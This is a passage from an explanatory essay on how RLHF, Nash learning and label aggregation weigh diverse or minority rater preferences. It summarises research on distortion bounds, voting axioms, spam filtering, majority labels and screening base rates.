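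Borda scores agree with average welfare if disagreement works like random noise that is equally large for every answer. The grant example breaks that condition, because users differ a great deal about B and hardly at all about A. Shirali and colleagues give another case, which they call "mediocrity promotion". Three equally large groups rate summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
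|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

With β = 1, the medium summary comes first because it wins 50.3 per cent of comparisons against each of the others, although it has the lowest average. Two groups care a lot about length, one wanting a short summary and the other a long one, and neither gets the length it prefers.

The ranking also depends on which alternatives the raters see. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two groups disagree about which of two answers is best, and both rank a third answer second. Raising the third answer's share of the sample from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. The researchers also tested this on real opinions, using a Pew survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They inferred each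 political group's utilities from its answers. The third option on the four-point scale had the highest Borda score, although it was no group's favourite, and "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. A modest change in how the alternatives were sampled changed the Borda winner. Survey answers aren't outcomes that people have to live with, so this is better evidence that the rankings are unstable than that anyone would be worse off.

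Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also manipulate a Borda count by misreporting their preferences, for example by marking down a strong rival to their favourite answer.

### How far can the average fall?

The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the grant example, the ratio for choosing A is 0.10/0.09, or about 1.1, but it is higher for some other populations. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced the term in voting theory in 2006. If voters rank their options without error, their ballots don't show how strong their preferences are, and the Borda rule has infinite distortion. Gölz and colleagues show that distortion is much lower when voters' choices are partly random.

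Some loss is unavoidable all the same. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

This is about β/2 for large β. It equals 2.53 at β = 5 and falls to 1 as β approaches 0, consistent with the straight-line approximation.

The proof constructs a population in which no amount of comparison data can identify the answer with the highest average utility. With β = 5, suppose 2.5 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. The other 97.5 per cent get 0.01 from every ordinary answer and nothing from the special one. The few strong preferences and the many weak ones cancel out, so every comparison between two answers comes out at 50 per cent. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.025, compared with about 0.01 for the others, but a developer can only guess which answer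 it is. When there are many answers, that guess is almost always wrong.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, attains this bound. It uses no rewards and instead sets up a game between two players. Each player chooses a lottery over answers, and its payoff is the margin by which people prefer its answer to the opponent's. The method trains the language model towards an equilibrium of the game, a lottery that no other lottery beats on average. Voting theorists call these maximal lotteries.

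To prove the guarantee, Gölz and colleagues enclose the S-curve between straight lines. For utilities between 0 and 1,

P(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ β(L·u(x) − ℓ·u(y))

Here L = 1/4 is the slope of the curve at its centre and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β is its average slope from the centre out to β. Averaging the inequality over users gives pooled win rates on the left and, because the right side is linear, average utilities on the right. The Nash lottery wins at least half its comparisons against the best possible policy, so the left side is at least zero. L times the Nash lottery's average utility is therefore at least ℓ times the best average, so the best average is at most L/ℓ times the Nash lottery's. This factor equals the lower bound given above.

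The derivation of the Borda rule's guarantee uses a similar inequality twice, so the guarantee is the square of that number, or about 6.4 at β = 5. The rule's true distortion is between roughly β and a multiple of β². The Copeland rule counts how many rivals each answer beats by a majority. According to *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026), it is close to the best of the rules that don't use a lottery, when judged by two common definitions of distortion together.

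These bounds also apply to some public rankings of AI models. Chatbot Arena has users compare the answers of two anonymous models and fits a single Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Gölz and colleagues calculate that the site's top-ranked model could be worse for the average user than a lower-ranked one by a factor of about β. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often, which could make the gap larger.

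### The exponential case and a reply

The penalty that keeps RLHF close to the original model, or reference model, opens the way to a much larger loss. Gölz and colleagues' example has three possible answers. With illustrative numbers for β = 5, the utilities are:

| Answer | 97% of users | 3% of users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.030 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.970 |

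Answer c is easily the best, but the reference model almost never produces it and the penalty keeps the trained model from doing so much more often. The practical choice is therefore between a and b, and a is better on average by a factor of more than six. Suppose that c appears in the comparison data 150 times as often as a or b. Almost all the evidence about a and b then comes from their contests with c, of which b wins 3.6 per cent and a wins 3.2 per cent, because a few users love b. The reward model therefore gives b the higher score, and RLHF trains the language model to produce it. Gölz and colleagues show that the loss in such examples can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning avoids this loss by testing each policy against others that the language model could actually adopt, and a beats b in 71 per cent of direct contests.

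In this example, the 97 per cent lose out. Distortion measures how far the average falls short, regardless of who loses, so a high figure does not by itself show that a method disadvantages minorities.

In their 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the two sources of answers. In the example, c dominates the comparison data but rarely comes from the reference model. The reply analyses a version of RLHF that clips rewards, which limits how extreme they can get. In a representative setting, its distortion is about βB, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' probabilities. An answer a million times as common in one source as in the other has a log ratio of only about 14. If the two sources match, the distortion is of order β, which is optimal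 up to a constant factor. The paper's lay summary concludes that RLHF does not usually break down just because users have diverse preferences.

I think the reply settles the question about the exponential. The textbook procedure also produces a match. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline in which raters compare answers from the fine-tuned model that RLHF then trains, and that model is normally also the reference. A developer who reuses comparisons of another model's answers would lose that protection. Even with a perfect match, the factor of β remains, so the students who need the grant information are no better off.

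### A good average guarantees no individual anything

In the grant example, Nash learning produces answer A every time, because A wins 56 per cent of the comparisons and there is no third option. A's average utility is 90 per cent of the best possible, well within the method's guarantee, but every low-income student gets zero. The comparisons mismeasure these students' interest, since answer B has the higher average utility. If the students made up 8 per cent of users instead of 10, the averages would be 0.092 for A and 0.08 for B. Answer A would then be correct, with a distortion of exactly 1, and the students would still get zero because other users' interests outweighed theirs. Gölz and colleagues say that a high average is "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a population with diverse preferences.

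A guarantee for everyone together does not carry over to any part of the population. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) makes this point about Nash learning, and asks whether one method could satisfy the bound for many overlapping groups at once. Training a separate lottery for each combination of K groups can mean 2^K learning problems, or 1,024 for ten groups, with the data split among them. Many of those combinations would contain few people, and a rare individual might have one to themselves. Even a group guarantee is a guarantee about an average. (Giving different groups different answers is a separate remedy, with its own costs.)

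Comparisons also can't show who is worst off. They show how much better one answer is than another for the same person, but adding 10 to all of that person's utilities wouldn't change any of their choices. Shirali and colleagues use this to argue that a weighted sum is the only kind of objective that comparison data can define without further assumptions. A rule that prioritizes the worst-off person, such as maximin, requires information about how well off people are to begin with, which a developer has to get from another source.

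### Reward learning can break voting axioms

Voting theorists judge a rule by axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward learning:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, and the reward model is able to express it, the rewards follow that ranking.

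They study reward models that describe each answer by a fixed list of features and score it by a weighted sum of them. Training such a model with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with almost any other convex loss, can violate both axioms. (Their published proof contains an incorrect value, but Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report that the result holds once it is corrected.)

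*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how training can overrule a unanimous preference. Suppose the two features are detail and clarity, and a single rater cares five times as much about clarity. One answer is much more detailed than the other two, which are nearly identical except that one is a little clearer and a little less detailed, so the rater prefers it. If the overall size of the reward model's weights is fixed, training puts almost all the weight on detail, because two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in detail. The model then ranks the last two answers the wrong way round. With several raters, disagreement limits the size of the weights even if nobody fixes it, because a large reward difference on a disputed comparison increases the training loss whichever answer scores higher.

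Everyone loses when a model overrides a unanimous preference, so these failures alone are not evidence of bias against minorities. But the budget goes mostly to differences that are large or common in the data. The model may well neglect a feature that matters in only a few comparisons, such as whether a screen reader can handle an answer's layout, even if no rater objects to that feature.

More flexible reward models don't remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks. Under suitable assumptions, Pareto optimality does hold for linear rewards if the comparisons are equally long and spread evenly over all directions in feature space, although majority consistency can still fail. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It ranks answers by their Copeland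 scores as far as unanimous preferences and the linear form allow. Nasipuri and colleagues penalise violations of the axioms during training. On a real dataset of deliberations, their linear reward violated the axioms 16 per cent less often than an ordinary Bradley–Terry one.

Xiao and colleagues defend current practice. In most training data a single person labels each comparison, and they prove that ordinary reward learning then satisfies pairwise majority consistency, provided the reward model can give any answer any score. This defence is weaker than it looks, because the "majority" on each pair is one person picked by chance. Where several people label the same pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing their labels with the majority verdict, which satisfies both axioms. In the grant example that would make things worse. With enough raters per pair, A's 56 per cent would become 100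 per cent, and the method would satisfy the majority axiom while ignoring the low-income students' votes and what they have at stake.

### What a little information about users recovers

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. In one of their proofs, they take any population, replace nine-tenths of it with people who are indifferent between all answers, and multiply the remaining tenth's utilities by ten. The average utility of every answer is unchanged, but most people now vote at random. Repeating this with larger factors makes the data look more and more like pure noise, whatever the true ranking was.

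A developer can get round this by assuming that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Under that assumption, Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator recovers the correct ranking by training the reward model only to predict which answer wins each comparison, ignoring the margin. On simulated users modelled on real people, where symmetry was not guaranteed, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. It doesn't help in the grant example, where preferences are lopsided and A wins the comparison anyway. The symmetry assumption rules out a small group with an unusually strong need unless a similar group has an equally strong preference the other way.

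The alternative is to collect more than one vote from each person. A pooled result of 56 per cent for A could come from the grant population, or from a population in which everyone mildly prefers A. We can't tell which from one vote per person. But if each person judges the same pair twice, independently, their two votes will agree 58 per cent of the time in the grant population and 51 per cent of the time if everyone mildly prefers A. Shirali and colleagues use this kind of information to correct DPO. They need two labels from the same person, which can be on different pairs, but they don't need to know who the person is. They use these labels to estimate how much preferences vary between people, and adjust the training objective accordingly.

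The correction is an improvement, but only approximate. It accounts for how widely preferences vary but not for how lopsided they are. In its basic form, it would still rank A above B in the grant example, because with only two answers and a moderate spread, it changes the size of the gap between them but not its direction.

A developer can find the correct ranking with much richer data. Suppose a representative of every type of user judges every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that a developer who keeps only the unanimous verdicts can recover the average exactly, because the odds of a unanimous vote for one answer over the other depend on the sum of everyone's utility gaps. For a panel of nine high-income students and one low-income student, unanimous votes would correctly favour B by 62 to 38. But only about one panel in 4,000 would be unanimous, and each panel requires ten labels. Shirali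 and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types, no training objective of this direct kind can get the right result while using the disagreements. A developer who wants to use all the data has to train a separate reward model for each type or person, which requires more training and storage.

It is not yet clear how much repetition is enough. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) addresses this for ranking AI models, where one person's answers may reveal little about another's. Two labels per person would at least be cheap to collect, but most of the benefit for people with unusual needs depends on some of them being among the raters.

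## Do trained models serve unusual people worse?

Having people with unusual needs among the raters helps only if training gives their data enough weight to change the model. Most machine-learning systems, including reward models, learn by minimising average loss. A loss function assigns a penalty to each wrong or uncertain prediction, and training adjusts the model to lower the mean penalty over all the examples. If group k supplies a share pₖ of the examples and has an average loss of Lₖ, training minimises

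L = Σ pₖLₖ

so a group that supplies 1 per cent of the data has 1 per cent of the weight.

### How 98 per cent accuracy can hide a group

Suppose a tax office tests a model that reads handwritten digits. Of the 10,000 test digits, 100 come from people with unusual handwriting.

| Writers | Digits | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 120 | 98.8% |
| Unusual | 100 | 80 | 20% |
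| All | 10,000 | 200 | 98% |

The model is 98 per cent accurate overall, but it misreads four-fifths of the unusual writers' digits. Its developer has time for one of two improvements. The first would cut the error rate for ordinary writers by one percentage point, which removes 99 errors. The second would correct all 80 errors for the unusual writers. If every error counts equally, the first reduces average loss more. It would raise overall accuracy to almost 99 per cent and leave accuracy for the unusual writers at 20 per cent.

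A small weight doesn't have to mean bad service, though. A model that can read both kinds of handwriting has a lower average loss than one that reads only the common kind, so training favours it. The unusual writers produce 1 per cent of the digits but account for 40 per cent of the errors, a share that would rise to 79 per cent after the first improvement. As training removes the ordinary errors, rare cases make up most of the remaining room for improvement.

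The conflict is unavoidable only when the same input calls for different answers. Suppose that a stroke with a long flag is a 1 when one writer in a hundred draws it and a 7 when anyone else does. If nothing else on the form shows who wrote it, the model with the lowest average loss reads it as a 7 every time. More data would only confirm that choice, because the other writers outweigh this one. If the rest of the form does reveal the writer's habits, a better model could get both right. The failure is then one of measurement, because the model had too few examples, or too little capacity, to learn the clue. (MaxMin-RLHF and other methods that train for the worst-served group change the weights, at some cost to everyone else.)

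### Rare images, compression and privacy

Image researchers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of example that each appear only a few times in a dataset. Feldman argued in 2020 that a model may have to memorise single examples from the tail to reach the lowest possible error, because it may see only one example of a given kind. If so, anything that limits memorising should hurt rare cases most, and two findings from 2019 fit that prediction. Hooker and colleagues removed most of the connections in image classifiers and found that overall accuracy hardly changed, while the damage fell mainly on a small set of unusual images. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that training with differential privacy lowered accuracy more for under-represented groups than for others.

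Differential privacy guarantees that removing one person's data changes the probability of any training result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number that the developer picks. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.1. Removing the data of 100 people who share a habit can change the probability by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. The same guarantee that protects a rare individual's privacy therefore means the model can learn almost nothing from someone who is the only person of their kind, although it can still learn a habit that 100 people share.

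Some recent work examines an earlier stage, when filters select the training data. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, reports that filtering with CLIP excluded LGBTQ+ people and older women out of proportion to their share of the raw data. CLIP is a model that scores how well an image matches its caption. Developers use such filters for quality control, and the exclusion happens before training assigns a weight to anyone's data.

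### Why filters remove honest dissenters

Twenty people rate how offensive a joke is on a scale from 0 to 10. Seventeen of them give it a 2 and three give it a 9. The three may belong to the group the joke mocks, or they may be clicking without reading, or trying to sabotage the dataset. The ratings are the same in each case, so no rule based only on these 20 numbers can distinguish these cases.

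Robust aggregation limits the influence of bad data by using statistics that a few extreme values can't move much. The mean rating of the joke is 3.05, but the median is 2, and it would still be 2 if nine of the twenty people gave the joke a 10. This protects the result against nine saboteurs, but it also means that nine honest people who find the joke appalling have no effect on it.

A developer who has each person's ratings of many items can better distinguish dissent from random clicking, because someone who clicks at random will follow no pattern. But *NUTMEG* (2025) points out that current models of rater competence treat consensus as correct and disagreement as error, so they risk dropping valid answers from minority subpopulations. It proposes a model that reduces noise while keeping those answers. This should help groups of dissenters, but it is less clear that it would help someone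 whose answers nobody shares.

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested how well such tools separate spam from dissent. Of the 22 datasets they considered, only two still contained the answers of known spammers. In one, 123 people judged 350 items for the safety of conversational AI, and the dataset's creators had marked 19 of those people as spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their work. The researchers scored every rater with three common tools, removed the lowest-scoring raters step by step, and compared the remaining answers with those of the genuine raters.

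On the crowdworker survey, none of the three tools ever classified people more accurately than a rule that removed nobody. On the safety dataset, two of them were slightly more accurate than that rule, but only while they removed fewer than 10 per cent of raters. The tools often removed people who disagreed. Once a tool had removed more than about 5 per cent of raters, the average rating moved away from the genuine raters' average, and the range of opinion usually narrowed.

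The filters failed because they were designed to catch people who disagreed with the majority. Most spammers gave answers that looked like anyone else's, and the few who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. In a task where most people usually answer "no", someone who clicks "no" on everything agrees with the majority more often than an honest person with unusual views does, so a filter based on agreement will remove the honest person first.

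This evidence comes from only two datasets, and the spammer labels came from quality checks that can also flag honest people on a bad day. In the safety dataset, following the advice to remove fewer than 5 per cent of raters would remove about six people and leave in at least 13 of the 19 spammers. The same worry applies to OpenAI's cut-off for choosing InstructGPT annotators, which also screened people by agreement.

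### Models built to predict individual raters

If pooling everyone's answers is the problem, one remedy is to predict each person's answers separately, which language researchers call a perspectivist approach. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) asked whether this works equally well for everyone. They collected 46 English datasets in which people had rated texts, for example for politeness, hate speech or sentiment, and ran 15 algorithms on each. Some algorithms infer a person's rating from the ratings of similar people, as film recommendation sites do. Others also use the text, and a few simple baselines predict an average. The researchers held back about 5 per cent of the ratings and measured how far each algorithm's predictions were from them.

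They described every rater by two numbers. The first is disagreement. For each text that a person rated, the researchers took the share of its other raters who gave a different rating, and then averaged these shares over the person's texts. The second is sparsity, the share of a dataset's texts that the person did not rate. They then fitted

error = α + β₁D + β₂S + γC

where D and S are disagreement and sparsity in standard deviations, and C adjusts for how many of the person's ratings were in the test. The constant α is different for every pairing of a dataset with an algorithm, so the comparison is always between people who rated the same dataset and whom the same algorithm tried to predict.

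| | Change in error per standard deviation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | +0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| Sparsity | +0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

Error here is the mean squared error divided by the square of the scale's range, so on a scale from 0 to 100 an increase of 0.025 is 250 squared points. If an algorithm is typically off by 30 points for an average rater, it would be off by about 34 for someone one standard deviation more dissenting and about 37 for someone two standard deviations out. The difference is moderate, but it recurred across very different methods. Leaving out any one of the six families of algorithms did not change the result much, so the simple baselines, which are bound to do badly for people far from the average, cannot fully explain it. The result also held when the researchers resampled the 16 families of datasets 10,000 times.

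More surprisingly, people who supplied more ratings did not get significantly better predictions. The long-tail account suggests they should, because it attributes models' failures on unusual people to a lack of data about them. Even the top of the confidence interval for the effect of sparsity (having few ratings) is only about an eighth of the estimate for disagreement. The likely reason is that these algorithms rely heavily on other people's ratings. Someone who has supplied 20 ratings in effect has thousands if 400 other raters think like them, but only 20 if nobody does.

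These correlations support the claim that, within a dataset, existing algorithms make worse predictions for people who disagree more. They don't show that disagreement causes the error, because something else about these people, such as careless clicking, could produce both. Nor do they show that collecting more ratings from a dissenter would be useless, because the researchers compared people who happened to give many or few ratings and did not add or remove ratings to see what changed. The disagreement score is also crude, since it treats a 4 and a 5 as just as different as a 1 and a 5. A bad prediction about someone harms them only if a system acts on it, for instance by choosing answers that it wrongly predicts they will like.

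### What majority labels teach a classifier

Most classifiers do not model individuals. In HateXplain, a widely used dataset of about 20,000 social-media posts, three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and researchers usually train on the majority label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on this dataset. One learned from majority labels, and another from soft labels, which record a two-to-one vote as 67 and 33 per cent. The third had a separate output for each of 106 frequent raters and averaged these outputs to reach a decision.

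| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy when raters disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.2 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Confidence in wrong answers between "hate speech" and "offensive" | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

All three models did much worse on disputed posts, which the overall accuracy of about 69 per cent doesn't show. The paper concludes that later training cannot recover a disagreement once a majority vote has hidden it.

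The gap in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a disputed post's majority label is partly a matter of luck. Suppose that a share p of all potential raters would call a post hate speech and the rest would call it offensive. Among cases where three randomly chosen raters split two to one, the majority says "hate speech" with probability

p²(1 − p) / [p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)²] = p

If opinion is divided 60 to 40, a model that always predicted the majority view of the whole pool would match the recorded label only 60 per cent of the time. The measured 58 per cent is close to that, so much of the gap may reflect how contestable the labels are rather than anything the models failed to learn.

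Soft labels and separate outputs also had little chance of helping dissenters. A label split 67 to 33 still favours the majority's answer, so a model that learns it perfectly will make the same choice. Separate outputs could in principle preserve a minority view, but averaging them at the end pools the raters again, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge. The last row of the table is better evidence of harm. When the model trained on majority labels was wrong about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, its average confidence was 0.71, which gives a moderator little reason to check. Both alternatives lowered the models' confidence when they made such mistakes, but did not make the mistakes less frequent.

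### Labels that no human chose

A model can also give an item a label that none of the item's human raters chose, which Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) call a ghost prediction in *The Ghost Annotator*. They had four small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, rate posts and comments in four content-moderation datasets. The larger models (7 and 8 billion parameters) were generally less confident than the smaller ones, but they were more confident in their ghost predictions. One explanation the paper offers is that larger models have absorbed the norms of majority cultures more strongly.

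Rates of ghost predictions are hard to compare between datasets because they depend on how many people rated each item. In the dataset with about 32 raters per comment, people used 92 per cent of the available labels on a typical comment, which left few labels that would count as ghosts if a model predicted them. In another, with about six raters per post, people used only 35 per cent, so a model that guessed at random would produce a ghost nearly two times in three.

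Lai and colleagues then measured which raters each model most resembled. They used three numbers to describe how unexpected each rater's labels were to the model, did the same for the model's ghost predictions, and ranked the raters by similarity. If demographic background made no difference, a quarter of every group would fall in the most similar quarter of raters. Only 21 or 22 per cent of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa did, compared with 28 or 29 per cent of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The African men were the largest group, with 169 raters, so the researchers conclude that recruiting more raters from a group will not by itself bring models closer to its views. They suspect that the differences come from the text the models were first trained on.

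The evidence for this is thin. A figure of 21 or 22 per cent means about 36 of the 169 men instead of 42, and chance typically moves such a count by five or six people. The pattern was very stable across models and datasets, but every test compared the models with the same raters, so the tests were not independent. The pattern also appeared only when the models' profiles came from the other three datasets. With profiles from the comments that these men had rated, the figure ranged from 13 to 27 per cent depending on the model.

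### Keeping disagreement in the training data

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI in 2026) directly compared ways of handling disagreement among raters when training language models. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers from 1 to 5 for toxicity and four other qualities. Raters disagreed on about 85 per cent of the answers. The researchers then trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, handling the disagreements in five ways, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. The label counts below follow from the study's design.

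| Treatment of disagreement | Toxicity labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 per cent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues think this suggests that disagreement between raters is informative, and that majority voting and consensus filtering suppress minority perspectives.

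Part of the advantage probably comes from the amount of data, since keeping every rating leaves three times as many labels as a majority vote, and requiring unanimity leaves very few. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both produce one label per answer, and averaging still did 45 per cent better. But this doesn't show that minority views made the difference, because averaging all three ratings also cancels some of the raters' random error. Majority voting often lacked that benefit. Three people using a five-point scale will often give three different ratings, and the study broke such ties at random, so the majority vote was often just one person's opinion. That would explain why majority voting did hardly better than using the first rating.

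Another limitation is that the experiment measured toxicity rather than how well the model served the people who had disagreed. A rater who found most of the answers harmless would have got a more cautious model than they asked for. The experiment does show that an aggregate can do better or worse depending on how much it keeps of what people said, since averaging is also an aggregate and it did better than counting votes.

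The same study trained models on the ratings of one group at a time, with equal numbers of ratings from each side. Women were more likely than men to give higher toxicity ratings, and models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic text, by 0.035. Models trained on liberals' or white people's ratings scored about 0.05 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on the ratings of conservatives or Black people. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, so a higher score means closer to that model's idea of emotional awareness, although two human experts agreed with its scores 85 per cent of the time on a sample of 50 answers. These results show that a model takes on some of its raters' outlook. But raters within each group agreed with one another only weakly, so balancing the groups would not ensure that the dissenters inside them had any influence.

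### Are dissenters just noisier?

Another possible explanation for much of this is that the people who disagree with everyone else also contradict themselves, because they are tired, careless or undecided. If so, no model could predict their answers well, and filtering them out would not be unfair to them.

Raters are inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where the same person had rated two very similar items on a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, the two ratings were at least 15 points apart in 20 per cent of cases. One person scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people judge how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36 per cent, but that includes pairs in which one prompt really was worse than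 the other. On the three pairs that differed only in wording, 29 per cent of ratings differed by more than 15 points. These figures come from few items, and people who give such answers may have no settled opinion for a model to learn.

Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how consistent people were. Differences between groups, such as the one between women and men over toxicity, are therefore unlikely to come from one group being more careless.

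The noise also does not cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive. Part of this could be due to the scale. Someone who answers at random will average about 50, which looks permissive if careful raters put most of the prompts well above that, and someone who rates everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, filtering out noisy raters changes the verdicts, and developers who do it should check in which direction.

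*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persists as more people answer, and that noise alone does not explain it. The HateXplain dataset allows a different test of whether disagreement is noise, because its raters highlighted the words that had led them to their label. If people disagreed because they had misread a post, those who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. For posts on the border between hateful and offensive, Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words that both raters had highlighted by the number that either had. The average was 0.59 for pairs who disagreed about the label and 0.57 for pairs who agreed, a difference well within chance. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. They seem to have noticed the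 same things but put the boundary between hateful and offensive in different places. With only three raters per post, though, it is impossible to tell whether any one of them would put it in the same place again.

It is unclear how much of the result from the 46 datasets is noise. Lowmanstone and colleagues relied on the datasets' creators to exclude invalid ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether dissenters are less consistent than other people. But we can calculate how noisy dissenters' ratings would have to be to account for the whole result. If a person's random errors are independent and equally large each time, no algorithm can achieve a mean squared error for that person lower than half the mean squared difference between two of their ratings of the same item. Suppose an average rater's repeated ratings typically differ by 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which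 makes this minimum about 112 squared points. If noise explained all of the extra error of 250, the minimum for someone one standard deviation more dissenting would be about 362, and their repeated ratings would typically differ by about 27 points.

A developer could check this by asking a few hundred raters some questions twice and comparing each person's consistency with their distance from everyone else. If dissenters repeat their answers as reliably as others do, the extra error comes from the model rather than from them. However, a repeat test alone isn't enough to decide whose ratings to keep. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting, when the developer means informative, will pass, and so will a spammer who always clicks "no". An honest person who is still making up their mind may fail.

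## Why does screening for rare events flag mostly harmless people?

Filtering out suspected spammers is a kind of screening, which means checking a whole population to find the few people who meet some description. The spam filters did badly because they relied on disagreement, which is a poor sign of spam. But even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms when its targets are rare enough.

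### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Three numbers determine how far we can trust a flag. The base rate, π, is the share of the population who really are cases. Sensitivity, s, is the share of cases that the test flags, and specificity, c, is the share of harmless people that it clears. Bayes' rule then gives the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who really are cases:

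PPV = sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)]

The numerator is the share of the population that the test correctly flags. The denominator is that share plus the share who are harmless but flagged by mistake.

Suppose a government screens 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom are planning an attack, with a test that is 99 per cent sensitive and 99 per cent specific. The test flags 99 of the 100 attackers. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 people flagged, just under 1 per cent, are planning an attack. The rest are harmless, even though the test clears 99 per cent of harmless people, because harmless people vastly outnumber attackers.

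The same test looks very different at other base rates:

| Cases per million people | Cases flagged | Harmless people flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 91.7% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% |
| 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 1 | about 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

Higher sensitivity would hardly help, because catching the hundredth attacker would add one correct flag to a list of 10,098. Higher specificity would help much more, because a test that cleared 99.99 per cent of harmless people would flag only about 100 of them, and about half of its flags would be correct.

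### How sure should a welfare maximiser be?

A low predictive value does not make screening a mistake, since a false alarm may cost little and a missed attack may cost a great deal. Let p be the probability that a particular person is a case, B the benefit of catching a case and C the cost of flagging a harmless person. Flagging someone raises expected welfare when pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

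p > C/(B + C)

The threshold is one-half if B and C are equal, and 1 per cent if B is 99 times as large as C. In the example above, the odds that a flagged person is an attacker are 1 to 101, so acting on the flags is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching an attacker is more than 101 times the harm of troubling a harmless person. A bag search easily meets that condition.

As B grows, the threshold falls towards zero. Once B exceeds 9,999 times C, flagging a person picked at random is worthwhile, so the government could skip the test. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one unidentified person among the world's 8 billion is about to kill a million others, who each have 15,000 days left to live. If confining everybody for a day would stop the attack, it would take away about 8 billion days of freedom and save 15 billion days of life. A planner who maximised the total would then lock up everyone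 on Earth, provided no better option existed and a day of freedom counted the same as a day of life.

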